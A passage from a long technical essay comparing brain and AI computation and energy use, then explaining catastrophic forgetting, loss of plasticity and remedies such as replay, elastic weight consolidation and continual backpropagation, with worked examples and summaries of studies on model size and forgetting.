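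The second point is good. The first is weaker, because a network that imitates a cell in detail shows what is enough to copy it, and thinking may not depend on all that detail. Carlsmith knew of the experiment and treated it as a reason his range might be too low, but he found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

AI agents now provide evidence that wasn't available for either estimate. In a data center full of H100s, 50 watt-hours powers about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If an agent uses that to finish a task that takes a person two hours, it has averaged about 10¹³ FLOP per second of the person's time. A brain running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would have done millions of times more arithmetic for the same result. The high estimate is therefore clearly far more than necessary for the work that agents can do. This comparison doesn't show how much computation the brain does, or how much would be needed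 for the tasks that agents still fail at.

### What each figure would mean

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that an H100 delivers 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second and costs $2.50 an hour at scale. With those assumptions, the choice of estimate changes everything else:

| Brain's FLOP per second | Cost of one human equivalent per hour | Power | Human equivalents on Colossus 2 | FLOP in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
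| 10¹⁵ | $2.50 | 1.75 kW | 1.5 million | 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | 175 kW | 15,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 10²⁰ | $250,000 | 175 MW | 15 | 10²⁹ |
| 10²¹ | $2.5 million | 1.75 GW | 1 or 2 | 10³⁰ |

If matching the brain takes 10²¹ operations per second, the largest known data centre could barely replace one person. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a target of $25 an hour for running such an AI, so they concluded that the cost had to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected cheaper chips to cut it only 10- to 100-fold and put the chance of reaching the target by 2043 at 16%. If matching the brain takes only 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hardware was already cheap enough when they wrote.

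Critics of present AI can use the brain to argue that models have too little computing or that they learn badly, but the last column shows that evidence for one argument weakens the other. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, Astra's training run used about a thousand lifetimes of human computation. Hardware then can't be what is missing, and Patel and Sutton have a strong case that the fault lies in how models learn. If a brain does 10²⁰, Astra has had about a hundredth of one lifetime, so its failings may come from too little computing. That would support Dettmers's position, or that of people who want to keep scaling if they can find the money.

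### Is the brain near the limit?

Cannell argues that evolution has left little room to improve the brain's efficiency. A synapse does roughly the same job as a multiplication in a neural network, but it uses a continuous signal instead of digits. The signal consists of charged particles whose number fluctuates at random, and Cannell calculates that it takes about 100,000 of them to match the precision of an 8-bit number. At the lowest useful voltage, all the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its wiring about the same. He puts the brain's actual consumption at around 10 watts. Shorter wires would save energy, but a brain a tenth as wide would have trouble getting rid of its heat, and would reach about 900°C if it could only radiate the heat away.

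He then estimates what a brain-sized network would need on ordinary chips. A single GPU from 2021 had roughly enough arithmetic speed but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and together they would be fast enough to run 1,000 copies of it, at about 1 kilowatt per copy. Running only one copy would be very wasteful, because reading the weights would take as much power as it would for 1,000 copies. Reading every weight once would take almost 3,000 joules, so reading them a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

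This is close to Dettmers's argument about the resources needed to move data, but Cannell draws a much more optimistic conclusion. If the brain is a conventional computer near its limits, it can't be doing vastly more than a GPU. He thought that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train 1,000 such agents in about a month, for around $1 million.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics. In principle, a computer can recover much of the energy used to represent a bit, and moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could use less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue version needs about 6,000. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers and agreed that he should say so more carefully, which makes his claim one about what engineers can build rather than about the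 laws of physics.

Ho and colleagues' estimate for ordinary silicon implies that an ideally efficient chip running on 20 watts could do about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That would be more than enough if a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, but far too few if it needs 10²⁰.

Other critics said that the brain's efficiency hardly mattered, because energy is a small part of the cost of computing. Electricity prices support this view. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, an AI could draw about 310 kilowatts, over 15,000 times as much power as a brain, before its electricity cost $25 an hour. Cannell's 1-kilowatt agent would use 8 cents of electricity an hour.

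Kokotajlo made a more general objection in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argued that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would work almost as well, so the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that powerful AI is hard to build. This seems right about energy but is less persuasive about learning from little data, because nobody can simply buy a thousand times more experience of one laboratory's slides or one employer's habits.

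### Building for 20 watts

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips try to avoid moving the weights. One design is a grid of wires, with input voltages on the rows and a small component at each crossing. How easily that component conducts represents a weight. The current through it equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up in each column:

current in a column = Σ (voltage on each row × conductance at the crossing)

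The grid therefore does the multiplication and addition a neural network needs without moving any weights. The drawback is noise, which makes components less precise as they shrink because fewer charges carry the signal.

The start-up Unconventional AI is trying a different design that computes with oscillators, circuits whose signals rise and fall in a regular rhythm. It hopes to sell computing that uses a fraction of today's power. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the company had generated images with this approach but had not yet built a chip, and that it would soon release schematics for one.

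Oak Lab is working mainly on the learning algorithm. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the company eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold, using only 20 watts. Suppose such an agent stores each weight in one byte and uses all of them five times a second, about the pace at which people take in words. Learning roughly triples the arithmetic:

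arithmetic = 3 × 2 × 10¹² × 5 = 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second ≈ 20 watts at an H100's best efficiency

reading the weights = 8 × 10¹² bits × 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit × 5 per second = 200 watts

Today's chips could almost do the arithmetic on 20 watts, but reading the weights from separate memory would take ten times that much power, not counting the power needed to write changes back. Oak Lab will need an agent that uses only a small part of its network at each step, or hardware that stores the weights where the arithmetic is done.

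Its first result is NetworkIDBD, a learning method by Sutton and Javed. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that the standard training rule spreads the blame for every error across all the weights, so a network learns random noise along with real patterns. NetworkIDBD gives credit only to signals that help to predict something. In Sutton and Javed's tests, it learned the real pattern without storing or replaying old data, while noise kept the standard rule from learning it. That could save a lot of computing, but it is a long way from a trillion weights on 20 watts. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* described the venture in July as still in its earliest stages.

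The brain proves that Oak Lab's goal is physically possible, because it thinks and keeps learning for decades on 20 watts. It doesn't prove that a general AI has to be that efficient. A billion of Cannell's agents running continuously would need 1,000 GW, about three quarters of America's generating capacity, while at 20 watts each they would need only 20 GW. Once the first general AI had been built, that difference in efficiency would determine how many the world could run.

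## Why neural networks forget, and why they can stop learning

A neural network trained on one task and then on another often loses its ability to do the first, whereas a person who learns to drive doesn't forget how to ride a bicycle.

### Two tasks and two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

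output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

In task A the input is (1, 0.5) and the right answer is 1. In task B the input is (0.5, 1) and the right answer is −1. Suppose both weights start at zero. Each training step moves a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so training on A raises the first weight twice as fast as the second, until the answer is right:

weights after training on A = (0.8, 0.4)

answer to A = 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1

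On task B these weights give 0.8, which is far too high. Training on B alone now lowers both weights, the second twice as fast as the first:

weights after training on B = (0.08, −1.04)

answer to B = 0.08 × 0.5 − 1.04 × 1 = −1

answer to A = 0.08 × 1 − 1.04 × 0.5 = −0.44

The network has learned B and lost A. Yet the weights (2, −2) give the right answer to both, so the network had room for both tasks all along. Training on B simply stopped at the first weights that got B right. If training keeps alternating between the tasks, the error on A shrinks by 36% with each round. After ten rounds the answer to A is 0.97 and the weights are very close to (2, −2). The order of training did the damage. (A network can also be too small for everything it has to learn, but that is a different problem, and more weights would fix it.)

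A general rule covers networks of any size. The gradient of a task is the list of slopes of its loss, one for each weight. After a small training step on B:

change in loss on A ≈ −(step size) × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot stands for multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the products. Learning B helps with A if the sum is positive and harms it if the sum is negative. Halfway through training on B, for example, the weights are (0.44, −0.32). If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are (−0.72, −0.36) for A and (0.45, 0.9) for B, and their dot product is −0.648. A step of size 0.01 on B therefore adds about 0.0065 to A's loss, which is 0.259 at that point. The first step on B does almost no harm, because A's gradient is zero while its answer is still right, but the damage builds up as the weights move.

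Tasks interfere only where their gradients overlap. Tasks that depend on different weights don't interfere, and even tasks that share every weight may not. If B's input had been (−0.5, 1), the dot product would have been zero throughout, and the network could have learned B without changing its answer to A.

### Sums, and the hippocampus

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with a network that learned arithmetic. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, then on the 17 that include a 2. Within about five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones had fallen to around 20%, and after fifteen rounds it got none of them right. Children often learn addition in the same order, but they don't forget the sums with 1 when they start on the sums with 2. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*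 credits McCloskey and Cohen with identifying and naming the problem.

The finding raised the question of why the brain, which also stores knowledge in the strengths of shared connections, doesn't forget in the same way. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed an answer in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They started from evidence in amnesia that damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. The hippocampus therefore seems to hold memories only temporarily.

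In their theory, a new memory first changes connections in the hippocampus, which learns fast. The hippocampus later reinstates the memory many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each repetition changes the connections there a little, and these changes add up to a lasting memory. Between repetitions the neocortex also learns about other things, so new and old experiences alternate, as A and B have to in the two-weight network. This slow mixing lets the neocortex find patterns across many experiences and prevents any single experience from disrupting what it already knows.

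According to Transformer, the hippocampus avoids overwriting its memories partly by storing new ones in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little. The brain may have other protections. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) reports a modelling study in which inhibition acts on particular dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. In the model, groups of neurons could overlap across several brain areas without erasing existing memories, but real brains may not use this mechanism.

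If McClelland and colleagues are right, the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by combining a fast learning system with a slow one. Ordinary neural network training has only the slow system, so engineers could copy the brain by adding a fast one.

### Replay

Replay, which mixes stored old examples into new training, is the most direct copy. In the two-weight network, storing A's single example and training on it again while learning B is enough to bring the weights to (2, −2).

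With millions of examples, the developer has to choose which ones to keep. Reservoir sampling is a common method. Once the store is full with k examples, the nth example to arrive replaces a random stored one with probability k/n. At any moment, every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the store.

Replay has been very hard to beat. A method called GDumb only stores a balanced sample of the examples it receives, then trains a new network from scratch on that sample at test time. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, it outperformed many sophisticated methods on standard tests. This result also cast doubt on the tests, since GDumb hardly learns continually.

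Replay fails when the developer can't keep the old data, perhaps because it is private, or when there is too much of it to sample well. A store of 10,000 examples can hold 1,000 from each of ten tasks but only ten from each of a thousand. Developers can try to avoid this with generative replay, which trains a second model to produce imitations of the old data. But the second model also has to keep learning without forgetting.

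### Protecting the weights that matter

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, needs no old examples while it learns the new task. After training on A, the software estimates how much each weight matters to A. It then trains on B with a penalty for moving the important weights:

loss to minimise = loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢᴬ)²

Here wᵢᴬ is the value that weight i had after task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ comes from Fisher information and is roughly the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's answers on A as weight i changes. If a small change to the weight would greatly change those answers, Fᵢ is large and the penalty holds the weight closer to wᵢᴬ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train one network on a series of scrambled-digit tasks and another on several Atari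 games, with much less forgetting than in ordinary training.

In the two-weight network, the penalty reduces forgetting of task A but doesn't prevent it. The importance of each weight to A is the square of its input, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. If the penalty is so weak that the network still learns B exactly, training now mostly changes the second weight, which matters less to A, and the weights end at about (0.59, −1.29). The answer to A is then −0.06, which is better than −0.44 but still badly wrong. With λ at 4.25, the answer to A improves to 0.47, so about half of A is still forgotten, and the network only half learns B, with an answer of −0.1.

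Training with the penalty can't reach (2, −2) because the penalty treats each weight separately. Moving there from (0.8, 0.4) raises the first weight by 1.2 and lowers the second by 2.4. These changes cancel exactly for task A, but the penalty still counts both. A penalty that also accounted for how each pair of weights interacts would avoid this, but a model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

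Giving each weight its own step size, as Sutton proposes, has a similar limit when the network trains on B alone. B's error pushes both weights down, and lowering either one lowers the answer to A. The best choice is to freeze the first weight, which leaves the answer to A at 0.1. But a large network may have many weights that A barely uses, and both methods are much more likely to work there.

Penalties of this kind also tend to fail when new categories arrive one after another and the network has to choose among all of them. A network might learn to tell cats from dogs, and later horses from cows. If nobody says which pair a picture belongs to, the network also has to tell dogs from cows, which it was never trained to do. Replay helps because it shows the network dogs and cows together, while protecting old weights doesn't teach it that distinction.

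### Separate and added parts

The third remedy gives each task its own weights. A progressive network adds a new column of units for every task and freezes the older columns. The new column receives the outputs of the old ones as input, so it can use their learned features without changing them. This makes forgetting impossible, but the network grows with every task. Someone also has to specify which column to use, and the old columns never benefit from later tasks.

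PackNet keeps the network the same size. After each task it removes the weights that matter least, freezes the rest and uses the freed weights for the next task. Eventually it runs out of free weights. If each task kept half of the weights still free, the tenth task would get about a thousandth of the network.

So all three remedies work, but their drawbacks grow with the number of tasks or with how much the tasks have in common. These drawbacks are tolerable for ten tasks with clear boundaries, but much less so for an assistant in an office, where nobody says when one task ends and another begins.

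Forgetting is also often less complete than the scores suggest. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites several studies in which a network did badly on an old task while its inner layers still held most of the relevant information. The interference was worst in the last layers, which turn that information into an answer, and retraining only those layers restored much of the old ability. This doesn't help a user who needs the right answer now, but a network can recover an old ability with far less training than it would need to learn it again.

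### When a network can no longer learn

After long training, a network may also learn something new less well than a fresh network with random weights would, even when it doesn't need to retain what it learned before. This is called loss of plasticity. Psychologists noticed it in small networks around 2000, but it attracted little attention until Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues tested it systematically with modern methods in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

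Their first test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pairing 1,000 kinds of object gave them about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then had to classify 200 new ones. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, and they did not test the network on old tasks, so a falling score could only mean that it was getting worse at learning.

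The network got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and only computes weighted sums of the pixels. The researchers tried a range of step sizes, but these affected only when the decline began.

In the second test, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100. The old pictures stayed in the training data, so forgetting played no part. At each stage, the researchers compared the network with a new one trained from scratch on the same pictures. At first the network trained in stages did better. After 40 kinds it began to do worse than the new one, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

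The worst failure came in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot with eight joints had to learn to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. PPO also failed when the friction never changed. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed every attempt. This is possible because a learner that acts changes its own data, and the robot met different situations as its way of walking changed.

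### What goes wrong inside

A network starts with small random weights, and training on earlier tasks alters them before a later task arrives. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity.

Some units die. The units in these networks add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. A unit whose total is negative for every example always outputs zero. The slope of the loss for its incoming weights is then zero too, so the training rule leaves them where they are:

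new weight = old weight − (step size × 0) = old weight

In a test with scrambled pictures of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks. The average weight also kept growing, and large weights are often associated with slower learning. The surviving units became more alike, so the next task had fewer distinct features to start from.

Some popular techniques made the decline worse, including Adam, which adjusts step sizes during training, and dropout, which switches off random units. L2 regularisation helped in many cases, as did Shrink and Perturb. L2 regularisation pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, much as weight decay does in language models. Shrink and Perturb does the same and also adds a little random noise.

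### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the usual procedure for working out the slopes that training needs. Continual backpropagation adds a way to replace units that contribute little. After every ordinary training step, the software does the following in each layer:

1. It updates a score for each unit, called its utility:

   new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |unit's output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

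   A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer hardly listens to it.

2. It counts the mature units, those that have gone more than a set number of steps since their last reset. It multiplies that count by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a running total.

3. When the total passes 1, it picks the mature unit with the lowest utility and gives its incoming weights new random values. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's answers.

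4. It sets the unit's utility and age to zero and subtracts 1 from the total. The waiting period protects the new unit, which would otherwise have the lowest utility in the layer and go straight back for replacement.

In the test with 100 kinds of picture, the replacement rate was 10⁻⁵ and the last layer had 512 units, so the algorithm replaced one unit in that layer about every 200 steps. That is enough to keep some fresh units available without disturbing the rest. The loss of plasticity disappeared, and the network finished with 76% accuracy on all 100 kinds. On the ImageNet pairs, the algorithm did better than every other method in the comparison. The walking robot also needed some L2 regularisation, because without it the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

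Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting deep learning needs a random component that ordinary training lacks, but their own results don't quite support this. With L2 regularisation, which has no random component, the network kept improving over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. L2 regularisation only partly solved the problem on the scrambled digits, so randomness helps, but nobody has shown that it is always necessary.

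*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) presents a later variant, which resets a unit when the evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing. The paper reports that it performed consistently better than competing methods and needed less tuning.

### The case that ordinary methods are enough

Lampinen thinks much of this trouble may come from how researchers test for it. Language models already use normalisation and weight decay, and the world they learn about may change more gradually than a sequence of unrelated tasks.

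Lyle, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the best support for the first point in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024). They found that plasticity loss has several independent causes. Besides dead units and growing weights, they describe units whose input is always positive. Such a unit passes its input on unchanged, so it adds nothing that a simpler network couldn't do. Training a network to output very large numbers also made it slower to learn new outputs, even when the data never changed. Fixing one cause leaves the others, which may be why single remedies had disappointed. Combining weight decay with layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, left very little plasticity loss and also helped in Atari games.

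They also tested the effect of abrupt changes. They trained a network to memorise random labels for pictures, then changed the labels in batches of different sizes, keeping the total number of changes the same. Changing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm. Changing 10% at a time caused a rapid decline, and changing all of them at once was worse.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits with random labels. When the labels changed all at once between tasks, its accuracy fell from perfect to chance within 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou instead blended the old labels into the new ones over 50 small steps between tasks, accuracy stayed close to perfect. A single halfway step helped only somewhat. For tasks with no natural halfway point, they gradually replaced old examples with new ones, which also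 worked well. This method needs the old data, though, so it is close to replay.

They also prove that a network can follow a changing task indefinitely, as long as each change shifts the best weights only slightly and the network adapts before the next one. The proof assumes that a good solution always lies close to the last one. This is plausible when a word's meaning drifts slowly, which is their example, but much less plausible when a robot enters a new building or an assistant moves from law to chemistry. In Liu and Mou's experiments the developer can make a sudden change more gradual, which is often impossible for a network learning in the real world.

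Normalisation is also less reliable than the argument requires. Dohare and colleagues found that it made matters worse, though they tested it without weight decay in that comparison. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) found that the effect depends on details. On the ImageNet pairs, a network with layer normalisation lost 17.8 points, but only 1.3 after a single change called centring. On scrambled digits the same change barely helped, and the network lost 8.8 points instead of 10.5.

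### Transformers lose plasticity too

The networks in most of these tests were small and old-fashioned. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test that used 100 kinds of picture, this time on a vision transformer, which applies the design behind language models to images. Even with layer normalisation and L2 regularisation, the transformer ended almost ten percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch.

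Much of the loss came from layer normalisation, which multiplies each rescaled value by a number, γ, that the network learns. In the long-trained transformer, γ had shrunk drastically, which weakened the slopes that earlier layers needed in order to learn. The researchers changed the multiplier from γ to 1 + γ, so that a γ near zero leaves the signal almost unchanged instead of nearly eliminating it. This reduced the gap to about four points. More than half of the original loss therefore came from one badly placed parameter, though an engineer could easily have mistaken the whole result for a fundamental limit of transformers.

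Resetting individual weights instead of whole units reduced the rest but did not eliminate it. The method picks the weights for which the weight times its slope is smallest, since removing those should change the loss least. Continual backpropagation, which had worked perfectly on the older network, became unstable on the last task.

Language models show the same tendency. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Each model was trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, and the cycle then repeated with new text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.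 All the models used layer normalisation and weight decay.

Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at learning it. The smallest declined after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The three smallest models also declined when trained on a mix of all eight languages from the start, so sudden switches between languages can't fully explain the decline. Switching did speed it up in the 27-million-weight model, which fell below its first result after 320 billion tokens when trained on one language at a time and after 475 billion when trained on the mix.

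The effect was small, however, and it came later in larger models. The researchers fitted this rule to the number of 5-billion-token blocks that a model with P weights can read before the decline starts:

blocks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

For a billion weights, the rule gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees well with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For a trillion weights, the rule gives about 540 trillion tokens, more than the low end of Epoch AI's forecast of the training data available to developers in 2030. That figure is very uncertain because it extends the rule to models 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. But if it is even roughly right, loss of plasticity does not limit the largest models today. It would matter for a model that kept learning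 for many years, or for a small one in a robot.

The researchers could not find a single cause for the decline. Dead or nearly silent units, growing weights, and attention that had become too narrow or too diffuse each appeared in only some of the declining models. Without a known cause, it is hard to know which remedy a larger model would need.

Solving this problem can conflict with preventing forgetting. The ideas behind continual backpropagation are half of the cure for forgetting that Sutton described to Sequoia Capital, but the published tests of that algorithm measured whether a network could still learn, not how much it forgot. They either kept the old examples in the training data or never tested the network on old tasks. The 2025 paper on vision transformers, which Sutton co-wrote, warns that resets probably make forgetting worse because they erase whatever the current task doesn't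 use, which may include knowledge from earlier tasks. The paper suggests judging each weight by its use in old tasks as well as new ones, and combining resets with replay, but it leaves both ideas for later work.

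## Do larger models forget less?

If forgetting fades as networks grow, developers can treat it as one more problem that extra computing solves. If it doesn't, they have to prevent it some other way whenever they update a model. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

### Size, width and a head start

The best evidence that size helps comes from image recognition. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) tested vision transformers pretrained on about 14 million labelled pictures. Each model learned to recognise five kinds of picture, including aeroplanes and cats, and then five others, including dogs and ships. The smallest model, with 5.7 million weights, lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five kinds, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less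 than half a percent. In earlier work on similar tests, an ordinary network lost close to 40% with no protection against forgetting, 20% with elastic weight consolidation and 5% with replay. A large pretrained network with no protection therefore did better than an ordinary one with replay.

The benefit of size depended on pretraining. Networks that started from random weights forgot more, and the bigger ones did no better than the smaller ones. Higher accuracy on the first task did not fully explain the pretrained networks' advantage. When Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training some of them early so that both groups began with the same accuracy, the pretrained ones still forgot less. The pretrained networks' internal responses to different kinds of picture also overlapped less, and the overlap shrank further as the models grew.

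Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) found in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* that wider networks forget less even without pretraining. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, rotated the digits to a new angle and trained again, for five angles in all. Widening each layer from 32 units to 2,048 reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. In the wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular, so learning one task interfered less with another. Adding layers didn't help and sometimes made forgetting worse.

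Six doublings of width removed only about 10 points of forgetting, or 1.7 per doubling. At that rate, removing the rest would take about 16 more doublings, making the network more than 50,000 times wider.

Even this benefit may depend on stopping training early. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained their networks for only five passes through each task's data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes a test in which three kinds of network trained for 30 passes, until they classified every training image correctly. Width then made hardly any difference to forgetting. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that training to high accuracy increased forgetting, and *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites evidence that longer training eliminates the benefit of scale. Pretrained networks seem less affected by long training. When Ramasesh and colleagues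 trained them on the first task for about ten times as long as necessary, the networks forgot no more than they had after shorter training.

### Language models

Companies train language models in several stages, as Lampinen points out, which suggests that these models forget as little as the pretrained image networks. However, developers choose the data for every stage, test the result and can discard it if it is bad. Their success shows that forgetting is manageable over a few carefully planned stages, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that has to learn every day from whatever data it encounters.

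Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger models forgot more. They trained each of four versions of the BLOOMZ model, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion weights, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. After each task they tested the model's general abilities. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by an average of 9.5% in the smallest model and 18.4% in the largest. Reading comprehension scores fell by 18% and 27%, respectively.

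Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have fallen further because they started higher. Their scores support this. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25%, and the smallest BLOOMZ started at only 27.2%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a way to correct for guessing. If a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options:

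share it knows = (k × accuracy − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

By this formula, the smallest model knew about 3% of the answers before the training and the largest about 11%. Afterwards the smallest scored below chance and the largest knew less than 1%. Both had lost nearly everything they knew, but the larger model had known more. The same correction reverses the trend in reading comprehension, where the questions also have four options:

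| Weights | Knew before | Knew after | Share forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 16% | 3% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 24% | 7% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 31% | 9% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 32% | 11% | 66% |

The correction is crude, since models rarely guess evenly. But it means these results are poor evidence that larger models forget more, and better evidence that a few billion weights don't prevent forgetting during long, narrow training. What the model had learned beforehand mattered more than its size. LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, lost 35% of its MMLU score, while Alpaca, the same model after training on varied instructions, lost 18%.

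Experiments on newer models have found that size has little or no effect on forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights to imitate good answers to science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three had to lose much of their general ability to do well on the new questions, and the trade-off was the same at every size. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material and found no consistent link between size and forgetting. After the legal training, an 80-billion-weight model scored 0.4% higher on a test of factual knowledge but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages, so testing only factual knowledge would have missed the loss.

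Harmon and colleagues studied nearly 30 combinations of model and training, chosen to reflect what developers commonly do. They counted the individual questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, so that learning about one American president wouldn't offset forgetting another. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate and was worst on questions about culture. Larger models usually forgot slightly less. Harmon and colleagues attribute the severe forgetting reported in academic studies to set-ups that differ from how developers train models.

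The results are mostly compatible. Size helps a little when the model has had broad pretraining and the developer trains it carefully, but it can't make up for careless training. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) show how much care can matter in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to classify the stance of Chinese texts, using several step sizes. With the smallest step, the model still correctly answered 97% of the questions it had previously got right on other tests. With a step a hundred times larger, it kept only 33% and also did worse on the new task. Changing the size of a language model has not made nearly as much difference in these experiments.

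### Room to spare

Larger models may forget less mainly because they have more room for new knowledge. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this with models of only 6 million weights, which were small enough to fill. One had trained on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000. The researchers then trained both on more Spanish, with a penalty for getting worse at what they had already learned. The model trained on less data improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The model trained on more data could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, however the researchers set the penalty. In a comparison of models that predicted text equally well, the larger ones forgot less.

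A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so the important quantity is how much it has already learned for its size. Many developers now train small models for a very long time, in some cases on 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models cost less to run. Such a model could forget more than an older one of the same size. Larger models will not necessarily forget less if developers increase the training data faster than the model size.

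Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report a similar pattern in learning. Small image networks that had first memorised random labels never became as good at a later task as networks that started with that task, but wide networks did. Language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights also did worse in English if they had spent the first half of their training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Harwani and Zheng increased the data along with the model size, so the larger models had no more spare capacity than the smaller ones. The language-model result is less convincing because the comparison models trained on English in both halves and so saw much more of it.

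Where there is room for it, replay prevents forgetting better than using a larger model does. A language model can also write its own replay data, without a second network. Before training starts, Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model and have it generate text without a prompt. This text resembles the data the model was pretrained on. They then train the model on the new material and penalise it whenever its predictions on the copy's text change. They tested this by teaching Verilog, a language for designing chips, to a version of Llama with 1 billion weights. Ordinary training lowered the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of the drop. The generated text worked as well as text from another developer's pretraining data, so a company doesn't need the original data to use this method.

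### Hidden or erased

A model that gets a question wrong may still have the answer stored in its weights. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* using invented people, so that they knew exactly which facts a model had been trained on. They first trained a transformer on two groups of people, A and B, until it could recall all their details. Then they trained it only on new people whose details resembled those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, but much of it came back as this training continued, even though the training included nobody from group A. Recall then slowly declined and did not recover.

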